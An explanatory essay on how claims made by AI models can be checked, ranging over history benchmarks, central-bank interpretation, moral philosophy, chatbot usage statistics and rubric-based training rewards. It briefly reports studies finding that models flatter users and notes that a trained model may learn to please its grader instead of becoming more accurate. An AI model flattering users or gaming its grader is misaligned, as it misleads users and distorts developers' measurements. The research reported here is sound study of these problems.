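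In 1964, the economic historian Robert Fogel tested the common belief that railways had been indispensable to American growth. He used records of freight rates and distances to estimate what it would have cost to move farm goods by water and wagon in 1890, allowing for extra canals that Americans might have dug. He concluded that national income would have been only a few per cent lower without railways. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later estimated a loss several times as large, mainly because they counted gains from the growth of manufacturers that had been using their resources inefficiently. Both studies rest on careful records, but they differ on how an economy without railways would have worked, and there are no records of such an economy to check them against.

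Some historians reject counterfactual history altogether. E. H. Carr called it a parlour game. Niall Ferguson defended it in 1997, but only for alternatives that surviving evidence shows people at the time seriously considered. Richard Evans objected that such accounts soon go far beyond any evidence. His objection is strongest for long chains of events. If each of five steps is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole chain is only 33% likely. Defenders usually reply that historians can't avoid counterfactuals altogether, since anyone who says that the energy shock caused high interest rates is also saying that rates would otherwise have been lower.

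### Whose judgment the answer key records

Tests of language models on history mostly cover facts, not counterfactuals. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) presents a well-known example, built from Seshat, a databank about past societies. The benchmark has 36,000 data points on about 600 societies, mostly from before the Industrial Revolution. For each question, the model must say whether something, such as writing, was present, absent, "inferred present" or "inferred absent" in a given society and period. The inferred answers are for cases where direct evidence is thin and experts rely on indirect evidence.

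Seven models scored between 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46% (GPT-4-Turbo) on balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on the four kinds of answer. Guessing gives 25%. Balanced accuracy doesn't reward a model for always answering "present", which is the right answer to 47% of the questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, an entry in a database of benchmarks, gives scores of about 53% for both GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B. If these scores are simply the percentage of correct answers, the models did only about 6 percentage points better than they would have by always answering "present".

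The models did better on earlier periods. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% for 8000–6000 BC and 38.7% for the years since 1500, although far more evidence survives from the later period. So the amount of surviving evidence doesn't predict how well a model will match the answer key. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with the complexity of recent societies.

All seven models are now old, and the Stanford entry lists no newer ones. Some benchmarks from 2026 go beyond multiple choice. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) uses open-ended history tasks from the Polish school-leaving exam, which are much harder for a program to mark, and compares the models' results with the spread of human results. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compares models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on questions about the Chinese imperial examinations. The best models were competitive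 on historical reasoning, but on questions of fact and the meaning of terms they were far behind historians who had reference books. A document search can check claims of those two kinds, so good search tools might close much of the gap.

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fell sharply on questions that models had not seen in training, on history outside the West, and on open-ended questions. Hutchinson submitted the paper in November 2025, so it can't cover this year's models. The June survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well models could represent the English-speaking world of 1831–1930. No model was fully persuasive, but reasoning models could usually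 recognise the weakness of their own answers.

A high score on HiST-LLM would show that a model agrees with the people who filled in the databank. Experts reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 data points. Research assistants, supervised by established scholars, coded the other 22,000, mostly from sources in English. Hauser and colleagues expect expert review to change fewer than 5% of the data, or at most about 1,100 of those 22,000. Experts also disagree among themselves. Their estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million.

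About a third of the answers in the key are inferences. If a model answers "present" where the key has "inferred present", it loses the mark even though it may be right about the past. This fairly tests whether the model knows how good the evidence is, but a developer who used the key as a reward would train the model to reproduce one team's reading of the scholarship. Seshat also records what is unknown or contested, but the benchmark uses only the four answers, so a model can't earn a mark by saying that nobody knows.

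## Interpretations and value judgments

The assistant's claim that the Bank of England's latest statement signals lower rates is hard to check, even though anyone can read the statement for free, because readers can disagree about what it implies. The assistant's last claim, that a predictable payment is worth its extra cost, is even harder to check, because two people could agree on every fact about the mortgage and still disagree about that.

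### Motives, rulings and open questions

Some questions of interpretation, such as why a central banker voted for a rate rise, have a definite answer that outsiders can't see, though part of it may come out later. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, publishes a one-page statement after each meeting, minutes about three weeks later and a full transcript after five years. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) gives an example from a meeting in December 2001. The statement was dovish, meaning it leaned towards lower rates, but the transcript shows that one speaker was hawkish, or inclined towards higher ones. Anyone who thought the statement expressed every member's view would have had to wait five years to learn they were wrong. The Bank of England withholds its transcripts for eight years. Even a transcript records only what people said in the room, which may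 differ from what they privately thought.

Other questions stay open until somebody with authority decides them. In 2024, an American appeals court had to decide whether an insurer should defend a landscaper over an injury on a trampoline he had installed in the ground. His policy covered "landscaping", and one of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of the word, as *Prompting from the bench* (2025) recounts. The court decided the case without settling what "landscaping" means, because the landscaper had stated on his application that he did no work on playground equipment.

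*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's comparison of a judge to the scorer in a game. The scorer applies the scoring rule but doesn't make it. The scorer's decision counts even if it is wrong, and spectators can still say that it was wrong. In the same way, "the court ruled that the policy doesn't cover this" is a claim about a record, while "the policy doesn't cover this" is a claim about a text, and one could be true while the other is false. Before the ruling, a claim about what the court will decide is a forecast, which a developer can score like any other forecast.

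Some questions of interpretation have no hidden answer and no ruling on the way. *Speaking of Language* (2026) mentions a well-known puzzle about a rule banning vehicles from a park. If the rule's writers never thought about electric scooters, searching their diaries won't show whether they meant to ban them. Informed readers may keep disagreeing, some because scooters have motors and others because they think the rule is about noise.

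### What agreement among readers shows

People can agree quite well about what a speaker meant if they have the context. *Op-Fed* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025) labelled 1,044 sentences from transcripts of the US Federal Open Market Committee, partly by whether each one supported the position "We should tighten monetary policy". On that question, humans matched the dataset's labels 89% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched them 61% of the time, though newer models may do better. *Op-Fed* estimates that 65% of the sentences can't be classified without context. For example, a reader can't understand "Yes, I'm fine with your proposal" without the previous nineteen sentences.

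The labels record the conclusions of careful readers, who can all be wrong in the same way. Kanganis and Keith criticise an earlier dataset that labels the sentence "In addition, U.S. inflation remains muted" as dovish. Low inflation often leads to lower interest rates, so readers who treat such statements as dovish could agree perfectly, even though the speaker may only have been describing prices.

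A question can have an answer even when people disagree about it. In 2002, two economists could have argued about whether the whole committee had shared the tone of the December statement, although the answer was already in a transcript that neither could read. Readers also disagree because they are careless or have understood the question differently. Metropolitansky and Larson's labellers, for instance, agreed much more after they discussed their instructions.

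In law, readers' own preferences make agreement harder to interpret. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes that legal scholars don't agree on how to judge which interpretations are accurate. It cites a study by Anup Malani and colleagues of nearly 1,000 law students, whose policy preferences were related even to whether they found a law ambiguous. This bias largely disappeared when the researchers asked whether ordinary readers would agree on the meaning. That question is also easier to check, because somebody can survey ordinary readers.

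Models may be able to predict how much readers will disagree. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2025) had a language model play 30 different traders reading the European Central Bank's press conferences. Across 293 events, disagreement among the simulated traders correlated at about 0.5 with volatility in interest-rate markets. A developer could use such a method to flag an ambiguous statement, but it wouldn't show which reading was correct.

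### Does the Bank's statement signal lower rates?

The November 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* describes policy as "not on a pre-set path", a statement on which the assistant's claim can be tested. The Bank's committee voted eight to one to raise Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%, and the other member wanted 4.25%. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023*, the governor, Andrew Bailey, told reporters that a long series of rises was not inevitable, but that this one was unlikely to be the last unless the conflict in the Middle East ended.

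The claim gets a different verdict for each possible meaning of "signals".

| Meaning | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Rate will probably fall soon | The committee had just raised it, and the governor thought another rise likely | False |
| Bank Rate will rise less than investors had expected | Investors expected about 5% by the end of 2027, and some members were reluctant to go further | Plausible, but readers differ |
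| Investors took the statement as a sign of lower rates | The pound and two-year government bond yields rose after the decision | Probably false |
| The committee intended to signal lower rates | Members published differing views about further rises | No sign of a shared intention |

Hannon uses the second meaning in *Bank of England hebt Zinsen erstmals seit Beginn des Iran-Kriegs an*, a Dow Jones report that describes the Bank as signalling a less aggressive response than many investors expected. But the *Financial Times*' *BoE leaves door open to further rate rises* (2026) refers to a "hawkish message", and Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) to a "hawkish surprise". The *Financial Times* was comparing the statement with the Bank's earlier tone, while Hannon was comparing it with market prices. Danske Bank's headline links the surprise to the vote, in which the only dissenter wanted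 a bigger rise. All three could be right, and a reader who knew only that one source called the Bank hawkish and another called it cautious would overestimate their disagreement.

It also helps to separate a statement's tone from its guidance about the next decision. *Reading Copom's Tone* (2026) does this for Brazil's central bank, whose August 2026 statement was hawkish in tone but ambiguous about which way rates would go.

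Some disagreement about the Bank of England's statement remained after everyone had time to read it. Late in November, EconoTimes' *Bank of England Projects Higher Payments for 6.5 Million Owner-Occupier Mortgages* (2026) reported that the Bank's own survey pointed to no change in interest rates on 17 December, while market prices implied an 80% chance of another rise. The December decision settles whether rates rise but not what the November statement signalled.

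For example, the February edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) described Bank Rate as "likely to be reduced further", and The Business Times' *Bank of England holds rates after narrow 5-4 vote, signals reduction ahead* reported it that way. War then broke out in the Middle East, energy prices rose, and the next change in Bank Rate was an increase, in November. If the assistant had made its claim in February, it would have read the statement correctly, but a developer who scored interpretations by what happened next would have penalised it.

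### Separating the facts from the values

The claim that a predictable payment is worth its extra cost relies on several facts that can be checked. The fixed mortgage costs £57 a month more than the variable one, plus the fee, but would cost £120 a month less if the variable rate rose to 6%. Estimating the likelihood of that rise requires a forecast. Whether the borrower could afford the increase depends on their income and spending, which their bank statements show.

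The remaining question is whether avoiding that risk is worth £57 a month. If the borrower states a preference, that is evidence for the claim "this borrower would rather pay £57 than worry". But the borrower may be asking whether they *should* feel that way, and their stated preference doesn't settle that.

Moral claims can also be split into factual premises and a value judgment. When a fixed deal ends, British lenders usually move the borrower to a higher variable rate, and some borrowers stay on it. Suppose somebody argues that this practice is wrong because lenders profit from their customers' forgetfulness. Published rates show whether these borrowers pay more. A survey could show how many forgot to switch and how many stayed on purpose, perhaps because they were about to sell. The lenders' accounts, which are partly private, would show how much of the extra money pays for cheap deals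 for new customers. None of this evidence shows whether it is wrong to profit from forgetfulness.

If the survey found that nearly everyone had stayed on purpose, the argument would fail, although somebody could still object to the practice for another reason. A checker should also watch for words such as "exploits" and "rip-off", which both assert a fact and condemn it. Before looking for evidence that "Lenders exploit loyal customers", the checker should separate the factual claim from the value judgment.

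### What could verify the rest?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of claim is left once the facts are gone, and therefore about whether anything could verify it.

Moral realists think that whether the lenders' practice is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If so, a verifier is possible in principle, but there is no agreed instrument for detecting moral facts. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral disagreement counts against realism. Moral codes vary with people's ways of life, and he found this easier to explain if ways of life shape moral beliefs than if people perceive moral facts, most of them badly. Realists reply that many moral disagreements come from factual errors or self-interest, and that nobody detects the truth of a mathematical axiom with an instrument either. Mathematicians do agree on what counts as a proof, however, and moral philosophers have no comparable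 standard. Mackie concluded that all claims of this kind are false, so a verifier built on his view would reject "this practice is wrong" without examining the practice.

In *Language, Truth and Logic*, A. J. Ayer argued that telling someone they were wrong to steal money states only that they stole it and adds a tone of disapproval, so the moral judgment adds nothing to verify. On his account, moral arguments are about facts. People try to show their opponents that they have misunderstood the situation, and if the opponents understand it perfectly and still feel differently, there is nothing left to argue about. Later expressivists developed the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes the broader family of views, which hold that, roughly speaking, moral statements have no truth conditions.

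Peter Geach raised a well-known difficulty for such views. Someone who says "If profiting from forgetfulness is wrong, then this charge is wrong" hasn't yet disapproved of anything. If they add that profiting from forgetfulness is wrong, it follows that the charge is wrong, but only if "wrong" means the same thing throughout. Simon Blackburn replied that the "if" sentence also expresses an attitude, namely disapproval of condemning profiting from forgetfulness without condemning the charge. On his account, anyone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has clashing attitudes. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) reports that most present-day noncognitivists follow his programme of explaining such features of moral language without moral facts. Critics doubt that a clash of attitudes amounts to a contradiction. If Blackburn is right, a checker could still look for inconsistent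 moral judgments, even without moral facts to compare them with.

Relativism makes moral claims much easier to check. If a claim is true or false only relative to a standard, such as a society's moral code, somebody can name the standard and find out whether the practice meets it. The usual objection is that this makes reformers wrong by definition, since an abolitionist in a society that accepted slavery would have been mistaken to condemn it. Relativists can answer that many abolitionists appealed to principles their society already professed, such as the equality of all people before God, so slavery failed by the society's own standard. This answer doesn't help a reformer who also rejects those principles. Relativism also leaves open whose standard an assistant should use when a borrower and a bank manager ask the same question.

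Constructivists replace the standard with a procedure. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they hold that any normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles for their society without knowing how rich or talented they will be. Checking a moral claim would mean running the procedure. But nobody can forget who they are, so a claim about what people would choose in that position is a counterfactual, and it is hard to check for the same reasons as a claim about what Bank Rate would have been without the energy shock. A panel of real people or a simulation could only approximate the procedure.

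Critics ask why anyone should accept the procedure. If its designers chose it because it gives the right answers, those answers were right before anyone ran it, as realists claim. If they chose it for some other reason, it is unclear why its results should bind anybody. Rawls replied that his procedure starts from an idea of citizens as free and equal, which he thought people in a democracy already share. He didn't claim that the procedure could establish this idea, so his argument has little force against somebody who rejects it.

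### What a model's moral score measures

Philosophers disagree about moral questions, so developers of moral benchmarks choose a standard and measure how well a model conforms to it. For *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The criteria cover points that good reasoning should include or avoid, and each has a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed each list of criteria. A model judge then marks which criteria an answer meets.

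The marking is cheap and fairly consistent. Two experts who independently marked answers from three models reached a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose a model judge that cost $1.91 to run in their comparison, because the most accurate judge cost $156.12 and was only slightly better. But the experts were judging whether an answer contained a particular point, which is much easier to agree on than what to do in a dilemma.

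The rubrics are designed not to favour either conclusion. The researchers asked two groups of experts to write good arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant, though a test with only 30 dilemmas could have missed a moderate bias. If one of the two answers is true, as realists believe, then the rubric gives true and false answers almost the same score, so the reward gap for the conclusion is close to zero. A model trained on such scores could learn to argue more carefully, but it wouldn't learn which answer is right. The experts' arguments fell far short of full marks, probably because no 500-word argument covers everything another expert considers important.

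The fourteen models in the study met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because a model can avoid harmful advice by recommending nothing. A later paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), challenges the low scores. Models wrote rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and the best captured 89% of the considerations that the human experts had listed. So models may be able to identify many points that they leave out of their answers. The 89% figure doesn't measure how many irrelevant or mistaken points the models also listed.

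In a smaller set of 150 cases, the researchers told the models which moral theory to apply. Models averaged 65.9% when reasoning as Kantians and 56.7% as followers of David Gauthier, who based morality on bargains between self-interested people. This is close to a check that a relativist could accept, because the moral standard is stated in the question.

Other studies use the verdicts of a crowd. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which the forum had decided against the poster. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in about half of their replies. This suggests that they flatter users, but the crowd's verdict is a weak standard of right and wrong. Voters read only one side of the quarrel, and the forum takes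 its verdict from the comment with the most votes, which doesn't show how divided people were. Every post in the test had gone against the poster, so a model that disagreed with the crowd at random would also have seemed to flatter users.

Some measures of flattery depend heavily on tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) counts, among other things, replies that offer emotional validation or use indirect language, as 98% of GPT-4o's replies to open-ended questions did. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested such measures by rewriting replies that people had posted. The rewrites reached the same conclusions but engaged more with the poster's point of view, and they scored higher for sycophancy. A model penalised for high scores might therefore learn to be curt while still agreeing with the user.

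A consistency check avoids this problem. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses pairs of posts that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides, and scores the models' verdicts without a model judge. On this forum, a verdict of "not the asshole" implies that the other person is at fault, so a model that gives it to both sides has contradicted itself. *ELEPHANT* found that models sided with both parties in 48% of cases. A developer could test the assistant this way by asking about the higher variable rate once as a forgetful borrower and once as the lender's manager. If the assistant calls the charge wrong to one and fair to the other, its answers can't both be right. But an assistant that tells everyone the charge is fair would pass, whether or not the charge is fair.

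## Estimating how much of what people ask lies beyond cheap checks

Only two of the seven claims in the mortgage answer, the monthly payment and today's Bank Rate, are easy to check. A developer who trains a model on easy checks needs to know whether that answer is typical. Nobody seems to have published a count of AI systems' claims sorted by what would settle them, but several studies have counted what people ask for, which is enough for a rough estimate.

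### What people ask ChatGPT

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model sort about 1.1 million messages, sent between May 2024 and June 2025, into 24 categories. No researcher read the messages. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing on its own.

By mid-2025, about 29% of messages sought practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice, health tips and ideas. Writing and seeking information each made up about 24%. Over the whole period, computer programming averaged 4.2%, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%.

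Programs can often check code and sums, and those last three categories add up to 7.6%. People can check the answers to many requests for information against records and documents, so adding the 24% brings the total to 31.6%.

However, that sum mixes two periods. The 24% comes from the end of the study, while the 7.6% is an average over a year in which technical requests fell from 12% of messages to about 5%. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, gives an average of 21.3% for seeking information, which lowers the total to 28.9%.

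More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated dataset on ChatGPT use. For September 2026, Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports 28.1% for practical guidance, 21.4% for writing and 20.2% for seeking information. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) adds 4.6% for "coding help". The dataset has only seven broad topics, and OpenAI's guide to an earlier release groups programming, mathematics and data analysis under "technical help", so the 4.6% probably covers all three.

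| Period | Technical help | Seeking information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed periods | 7.6% | 24% | 31.6% |
| Average, May 2024 to June 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 28.9% |
| September 2026 | 4.6% | 20.2% | 24.8% |

Part of the apparent drop in checkable questions in the table may come from the change of dataset. Signals sorts messages using the same instructions as the 2025 study, but in June 2025 seeking information made up 18.3% of messages in Signals and about 24% in the study. The study took one message from each conversation, which would overcount requests for facts if people need fewer messages to get a fact than to polish a letter. That could explain the gap in June 2025, but not why the study's figure for July 2024 (14%) was lower than the one in Signals (16.7%). The June 2025 gap of almost six points is larger than most of the changes within either dataset.

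### Requests that the counts leave out

Both datasets cover only adults' personal accounts. They leave out companies' accounts, software that calls OpenAI's models directly, and coding agents such as Codex. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical requests fell partly because programmers had moved to such tools. They also cite research in which 33% of work-related conversations with Claude concerned programming.

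The share of checkable requests is therefore probably higher across all AI use than in ChatGPT. If coding tools received a fifth of all requests, and programs could check all of those, the September total would rise from 24.8% to about 40%. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the real share is hard to measure because the products have no common unit. A coding agent may work for hours on a single request, while somebody planning a holiday may send fifty messages.

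### Topics are a poor guide to checks

Some requests in the "checkable" topics are hard to check. Among work-related messages about technical help, Chatterji and colleagues found that as many asked for information or advice as asked for a finished product. Someone who asks why a program is slow gets an explanation, which a test suite can't check. People who do ask for a program rarely supply tests. If only half of the technical requests end in something that a program could run or calculate, the 7.6% becomes 3.8%. Seeking information also includes shopping questions, such as which laptop to buy, that can't be settled by consulting a document.

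Other topics include more checkable requests than you might expect from their names. Tutoring, a kind of practical guidance, made up 10.2% of all messages, and much of what a tutor says can be checked in textbooks. General how-to advice made up another 8.5%, and instructions such as how to reset a router can often be checked in a manual. Counting all tutoring and how-to advice as checkable would raise the checkable share from 28.9% to 47.6%.

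Editing and translation don't fit well into either group. They accounted for 10.6% and 4.5% of messages, according to Forklightning, a blog by one of the study's authors. A checker can compare an edited letter with the original to see whether a date has changed, but can't settle whether the new version reads better. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages concerned images and other media. A drawing of a dragon makes no claim, so requests like this lie outside cheap checks only because there is nothing to check.

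The share of requests whose answers can't be checked easily depends on what counts as checkable. It is about half if every lesson and every piece of how-to advice counts, about 70% to 75% if all technical help and all requests for information count, and 96% if only what a program can run counts.

### Facts and interpretation in conversations with Claude

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic sorted 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 by the kind of answer Claude gave instead of by topic. They used a language model to classify whether Claude's responses relied mainly on facts or required significant interpretation. The second group contained 308,210 conversations, or 44.0%.

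Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of these labels. If that rate holds for the whole set, wrong labels can't have changed the result much. The true share would be 38% if all the errors were factual conversations that the model labeled subjective, and 50% if they were all the reverse. If both kinds of conversation were equally likely to be mislabeled, it would be about 43%.

So 56% of the conversations were mainly factual, about twice the share of ChatGPT messages under the middle definition above. Claude's users probably ask for more code, which would explain some of the difference. The rest may come from the question the model had to answer. A conversation can rely on facts that nobody can easily check, such as the contents of a private contract. It can also require interpretation and still contain many checkable claims, such as the dates in an essay on the causes of the First World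 War.

Much of the interpretation in the 44% of conversations classed as "subjective" probably concerned how to do a job well, such as how formal to make a letter, rather than moral questions. The researchers found that the values Claude expressed most often in those conversations were helpfulness (23.4%) and professionalism (22.9%).

### Checkable claims in uncheckable requests

The studies so far label each message or conversation as a whole. Joko and colleagues instead looked at individual claims within the answers. Their 3,000 conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT models that users had agreed to share. They kept only English conversations and removed those about mathematics or code, which were about a fifth of the total. They then identified the claims "worth checking", meaning those that somebody ought to verify against an outside source, unlike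 "water is wet".

Many of these claims appeared where the user hadn't asked for information. One user wanted a fake lawsuit about being punched in a park in Ontario, and the model cited a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist. Another was writing a story about English knights visiting Japan in the fourteenth century and wanted it to be realistic. The model said that the samurai of the time followed a code called Bushido, a claim a historian could check. The user also asked how each side would have exploited the meeting politically, and nobody can check the answer, because the meeting never happened.

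Two of the researchers judged 200 of the extracted claims, and a third settled their disagreements. To get a cautious estimate, they multiplied two numbers:

*share of conversations = share with any extracted claim × share of sampled claims worth checking*

They did this for both extraction methods, which disagreed widely about the number of claims. One method gives 45.1% × 40%, or 18% of conversations, and the other gives 79.0% × 64%, or 51%.

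This calculation treats each conversation as if it contained at most one claim, although the average number of claims was 10 or 30. If a conversation contains ten claims and each independently has a 40% chance of being worth checking, the chance that none is worth checking is only 0.6%. The researchers therefore also had language models judge every claim. Based on those judgments, between 32% and 76% of conversations contained at least one claim worth checking.

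The choice of extraction method affects the estimate more than the judgment about what is worth checking. The first method found a claim worth checking in 41% of conversations and the second in 76%, using the combination of judging models that agreed best with the researchers' own labels. Both shares are close to their maximums, because the two methods found claims of any kind in only 45% and 79% of conversations. In creative writing, 41% to 58% of answers contained a claim worth checking.

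These figures show how often people need to check a claim, but some of those claims may be impossible to check. WildChat's users may also be unusual, since they chose to make their conversations public.

Conversely, a simple question can get an answer that goes beyond the facts. Someone who asks for today's Bank Rate may hear that it is 4% "and this is a good time to fix". Only the rate is easy to check, but a topic count would put the whole exchange under "seeking information".

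### From requests to claims

To turn the count of requests into an estimate for claims, we would need to know what share of claims can be checked cheaply, both in answers to checkable kinds of request and in all other answers. Nobody has measured either share. The table shows the estimates that three guesses would give, assuming that 28.9% of requests are of checkable kinds and that every answer contains the same number of claims.

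| Cheap claims in answers to checkable kinds of request | Cheap claims in other answers | Cheap claims overall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 24% |
| 80% | 30% | 44% |
| 90% | 60% | 69% |

On these guesses, about a third to three-quarters of claims lie beyond cheap checks. The second column matters much more than the first. Going from 60% to 90% in the first column adds 9 points to the total, while going from 10% to 60% in the second adds 36. The mortgage answer belongs in the second column, as practical guidance, and two of its seven claims (29%) can be checked cheaply. A better count of topics would therefore do little to narrow the range. Sorting the claims in a few hundred answers to requests for advice and writing would help more.

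### Tasks at work

About 32% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026 were related to work, according to Search Engine Journal. These messages show which tasks people already bring to an assistant, but not which tasks a developer could train one to do. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates how feasible it would be to train a model by reinforcement learning on each of the 17,951 tasks in O*NET, a US database that covers 894 occupations.

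Language models rated the tasks. The main one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first excluded the 43.9% that require a physical body, such as laying stone. It then scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how cheaply software can simulate the setting, how quickly feedback arrives and how many successive decisions the task involves.

Verification averaged 5.2, the second-lowest score. Only task variability scored lower, at 4.4, which means that cases of the same task tend to differ a lot. Two dimensions shared the highest average, 6.6: whether the task produces something a person can inspect, and whether software can reach the tools it requires. So office work usually produces a document that can be inspected, but it is often hard to tell whether the document is right.

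Verification scores varied widely around the average. At least a quarter of the non-physical tasks scored 7 or more, and at least a quarter scored 3 or less. Even a 7 doesn't mean that a cheap check exists today, because the model's instructions were to count methods that might plausibly work within five years, including model judges. A model judge can score a strategy memo against a list of criteria, but this doesn't establish that the strategy will succeed.

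Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, rated the same tasks. All three ranked the occupations in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.97, and each pair agreed on whether a task was physical at least 93.6% of the time. They agreed less on the scores themselves. GLM-5.3 gave non-physical tasks an average of 59.6 on the combined 100-point index, while the other two gave them about 52. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any estimate of the percentage of work that is trainable. Even the ranking could be wrong if the models make the same mistakes about jobs, and the researchers have not yet tested it against actual automation.

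They also compared the index with older scores for whether a language model can at least halve the time a task takes. For non-physical tasks, the correlation across occupations was 0.55 when the older score counted only what a language model can do alone, and −0.10 when it used people's ratings of what a model can do with additional software. The two measures disagreed most about research, engineering and writing, where a model can save a lot of time but it is hard to tell whether the result is good. If people use an assistant for work where it saves them time, many of their requests will come from fields like these.

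The index also doesn't account for how many people do each task. A task that millions of clerks do every day counts as much as one that a few hundred specialists do once a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work-related messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities from the same American database. To correct the index, somebody could match its tasks to those activities and give more weight to the ones for which people already use ChatGPT.

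### What depends on each claim

All of these counts give a claim about a football score the same weight as a claim about a tumour. Suppose an assistant answers nine trivia questions correctly and then tells a borrower to fix their mortgage rate. Nine of the ten claims are easy to check, but if a wrong trivia answer costs nothing and a wrong recommendation costs £5,000, the borrower's entire potential loss comes from the tenth.

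No existing dataset gives the share of claims in each class weighted by how much depends on them:

*weighted share of a class = total weight of claims in the class ÷ total weight of all claims*

The weight of a claim is the chance that the user will act on it, multiplied by what the user would lose by acting on it if it is false.

To measure this share, researchers could sample conversations from chat assistants, company accounts and coding agents, with the users' permission. They would extract the claims by at least two methods, and three people would classify each claim in the same way as the seven in the mortgage answer. Because people can be wrong about which claims can be checked, the researchers would also try to check a random subset within a fixed time limit, such as a minute of computing or ten minutes of a specialist's time.

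The weights are harder to measure. Asking users how important each claim was would help, but people often don't know which part of an answer persuaded them. The researchers could instead show some users the full answer and similar users the same answer with one randomly chosen claim removed, then compare their decisions. Specialists would estimate the loss from a wrong decision, because observing it would involve the same delays and confounding as a trial of advice.

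To estimate a share near 50% to within three percentage points, researchers need about 1,070 independent claims. But claims in the same conversation resemble one another. With 20 claims per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the study would need about 7,150 claims from 360 conversations. If stakes were so unequal that 5% of conversations carried half of the total weight, it would need roughly five times as many, or about 1,900 conversations and 38,000 claims. If three people paid $60 an hour each spent two minutes on every claim, the sorting would cost about $230,000. Sampling conversations about health, money and law more heavily would reduce the cost.

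Getting permission to read conversations is probably the biggest obstacle. People who let strangers read theirs may leave out the ones about debts, illnesses and divorces, where mistakes do the most harm. Chatterji and colleagues avoided having people read private conversations by testing their sorting model on public WildChat conversations and then running it on the private ones. A developer could do the same here by having people sort and weigh the claims in volunteers' conversations, training a model to imitate their judgments, and running it on everyone else's conversations. Volunteers may not discuss their debts the way other users do, so the weights the model gives to claims would be least certain for the conversations that most affect the result.

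## Choosing a substitute when no cheap check exists

A developer who can't check a claim cheaply can leave it out of training or reward it by some other standard. If the developer leaves it out, a careful forecast earns the same reward as an invented one. The usual substitutes all measure something other than truth, so how well each works depends on how closely its measure tracks the truth and whether it still does after a model has trained on it.

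### Rubrics and model judges

With a rubric, a model judge marks which items on a written list of criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions. For each question, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each marked essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. One version of the reward was

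*reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria*

A rubric for the mortgage question might give a weight of 1 to mentioning the early repayment charge, 0.9 to making no promises about future rates, 0.7 to saying that a variable rate can rise, and 0.3 to including a worked example. An answer that does everything except mention the charge scores 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or 0.66. In another version, which did better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

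The researchers compared several rewards on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

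GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards and also graded the main tests, so the model may have improved partly by learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The rubrics also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, but the relative gain was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

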